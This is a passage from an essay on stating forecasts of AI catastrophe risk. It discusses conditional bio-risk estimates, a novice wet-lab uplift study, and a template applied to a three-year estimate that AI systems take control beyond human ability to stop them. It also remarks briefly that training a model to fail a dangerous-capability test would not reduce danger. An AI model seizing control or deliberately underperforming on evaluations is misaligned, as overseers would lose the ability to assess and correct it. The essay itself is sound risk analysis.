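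OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. A reader could then replace the 0.3% with 1.5% without waiting for another survey, which is a major advantage of publishing conditional estimates in advance. But the virology test is only a sign of danger, so a company couldn't make the world safer by training its model to fail it. Observing a slowdown differs from causing one for the same reason.

A later survey suggests that forecasters don't always change their minds as their conditional estimates imply. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, conducted several months after o3's result. The respondents' median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that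 did $1 trillion of damage. They were not the same people as in the earlier survey, so nobody had necessarily contradicted themselves. But success on a written test may also have seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it.

The new group also predicted the results of an experiment. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. The forecasters expected 12% of the novices without AI and 27% of those with it to complete the three most important tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put it at 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If somebody runs that experiment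 and gets that result, researchers can check whether the forecasters raise their estimate as much as they predicted.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a similar method for a narrower event, an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. The estimated annual risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza. A study of how well AI helps people plan attacks also finds a significant effect.

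Both projects used conditions that people could check, such as a test score or a law. Forecasters of AI takeover often use conditions like "if alignment is solved", but people could still disagree about whether that condition had been met even as a catastrophe began. Forecasters could instead estimate the risk if outside inspectors approve every large training run, or if a leading company pauses for six months before letting AI systems run its research.

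### What a usable estimate would state

Forecasters who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe should state the event and the period the estimate covers. They should also give the chance that AI capable of causing the event arrives within that period, and describe the safety work and pace of development they assume. If the estimate depends on a condition, they should say how likely they think the condition is and what the risk would be without it. They should also say how precise the figure is, whether they have adjusted it towards other people's opinions, and what evidence would change it.

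The table applies this template to Christiano's coin-flip estimate from November 2026, one of the more carefully stated figures in the field. Cells are empty where published accounts of the lecture don't give his answer.

| Item | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems "call the shots" and nobody can stop them |
| Period | the next three years |
| Probability | "something like a coin flip" |
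| Chance that AI capable of takeover arrives in time | |
| Safety work | |
| Pace of development | as rapid as possible |
| Chance of that pace | |
| Risk at a slower pace | "exceptionally high" even if governments brake hard, but no number |
| Precision | |
| Adjusted for other people's opinions? | |
| Evidence that would change the estimate | |

Readers can partly fill in one of the empty cells. If Christiano puts the risk at full speed at 50%, he must think AI capable of takeover is at least 50% likely to arrive within three years at that pace. If he thinks arrival is 80% likely, his estimate of the risk given arrival must be about 63%.

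For a government, the most important missing figures are the chance that development continues at full speed and the risk if it doesn't. Christiano could have given both by saying, for example, "50% if developers race, which I think is 40% likely, and 30% if governments slow them down." The 40% and 30% are invented, but with figures like these, readers could calculate an overall risk of 38% and see that he associated a slowdown with a risk 20 percentage points lower.
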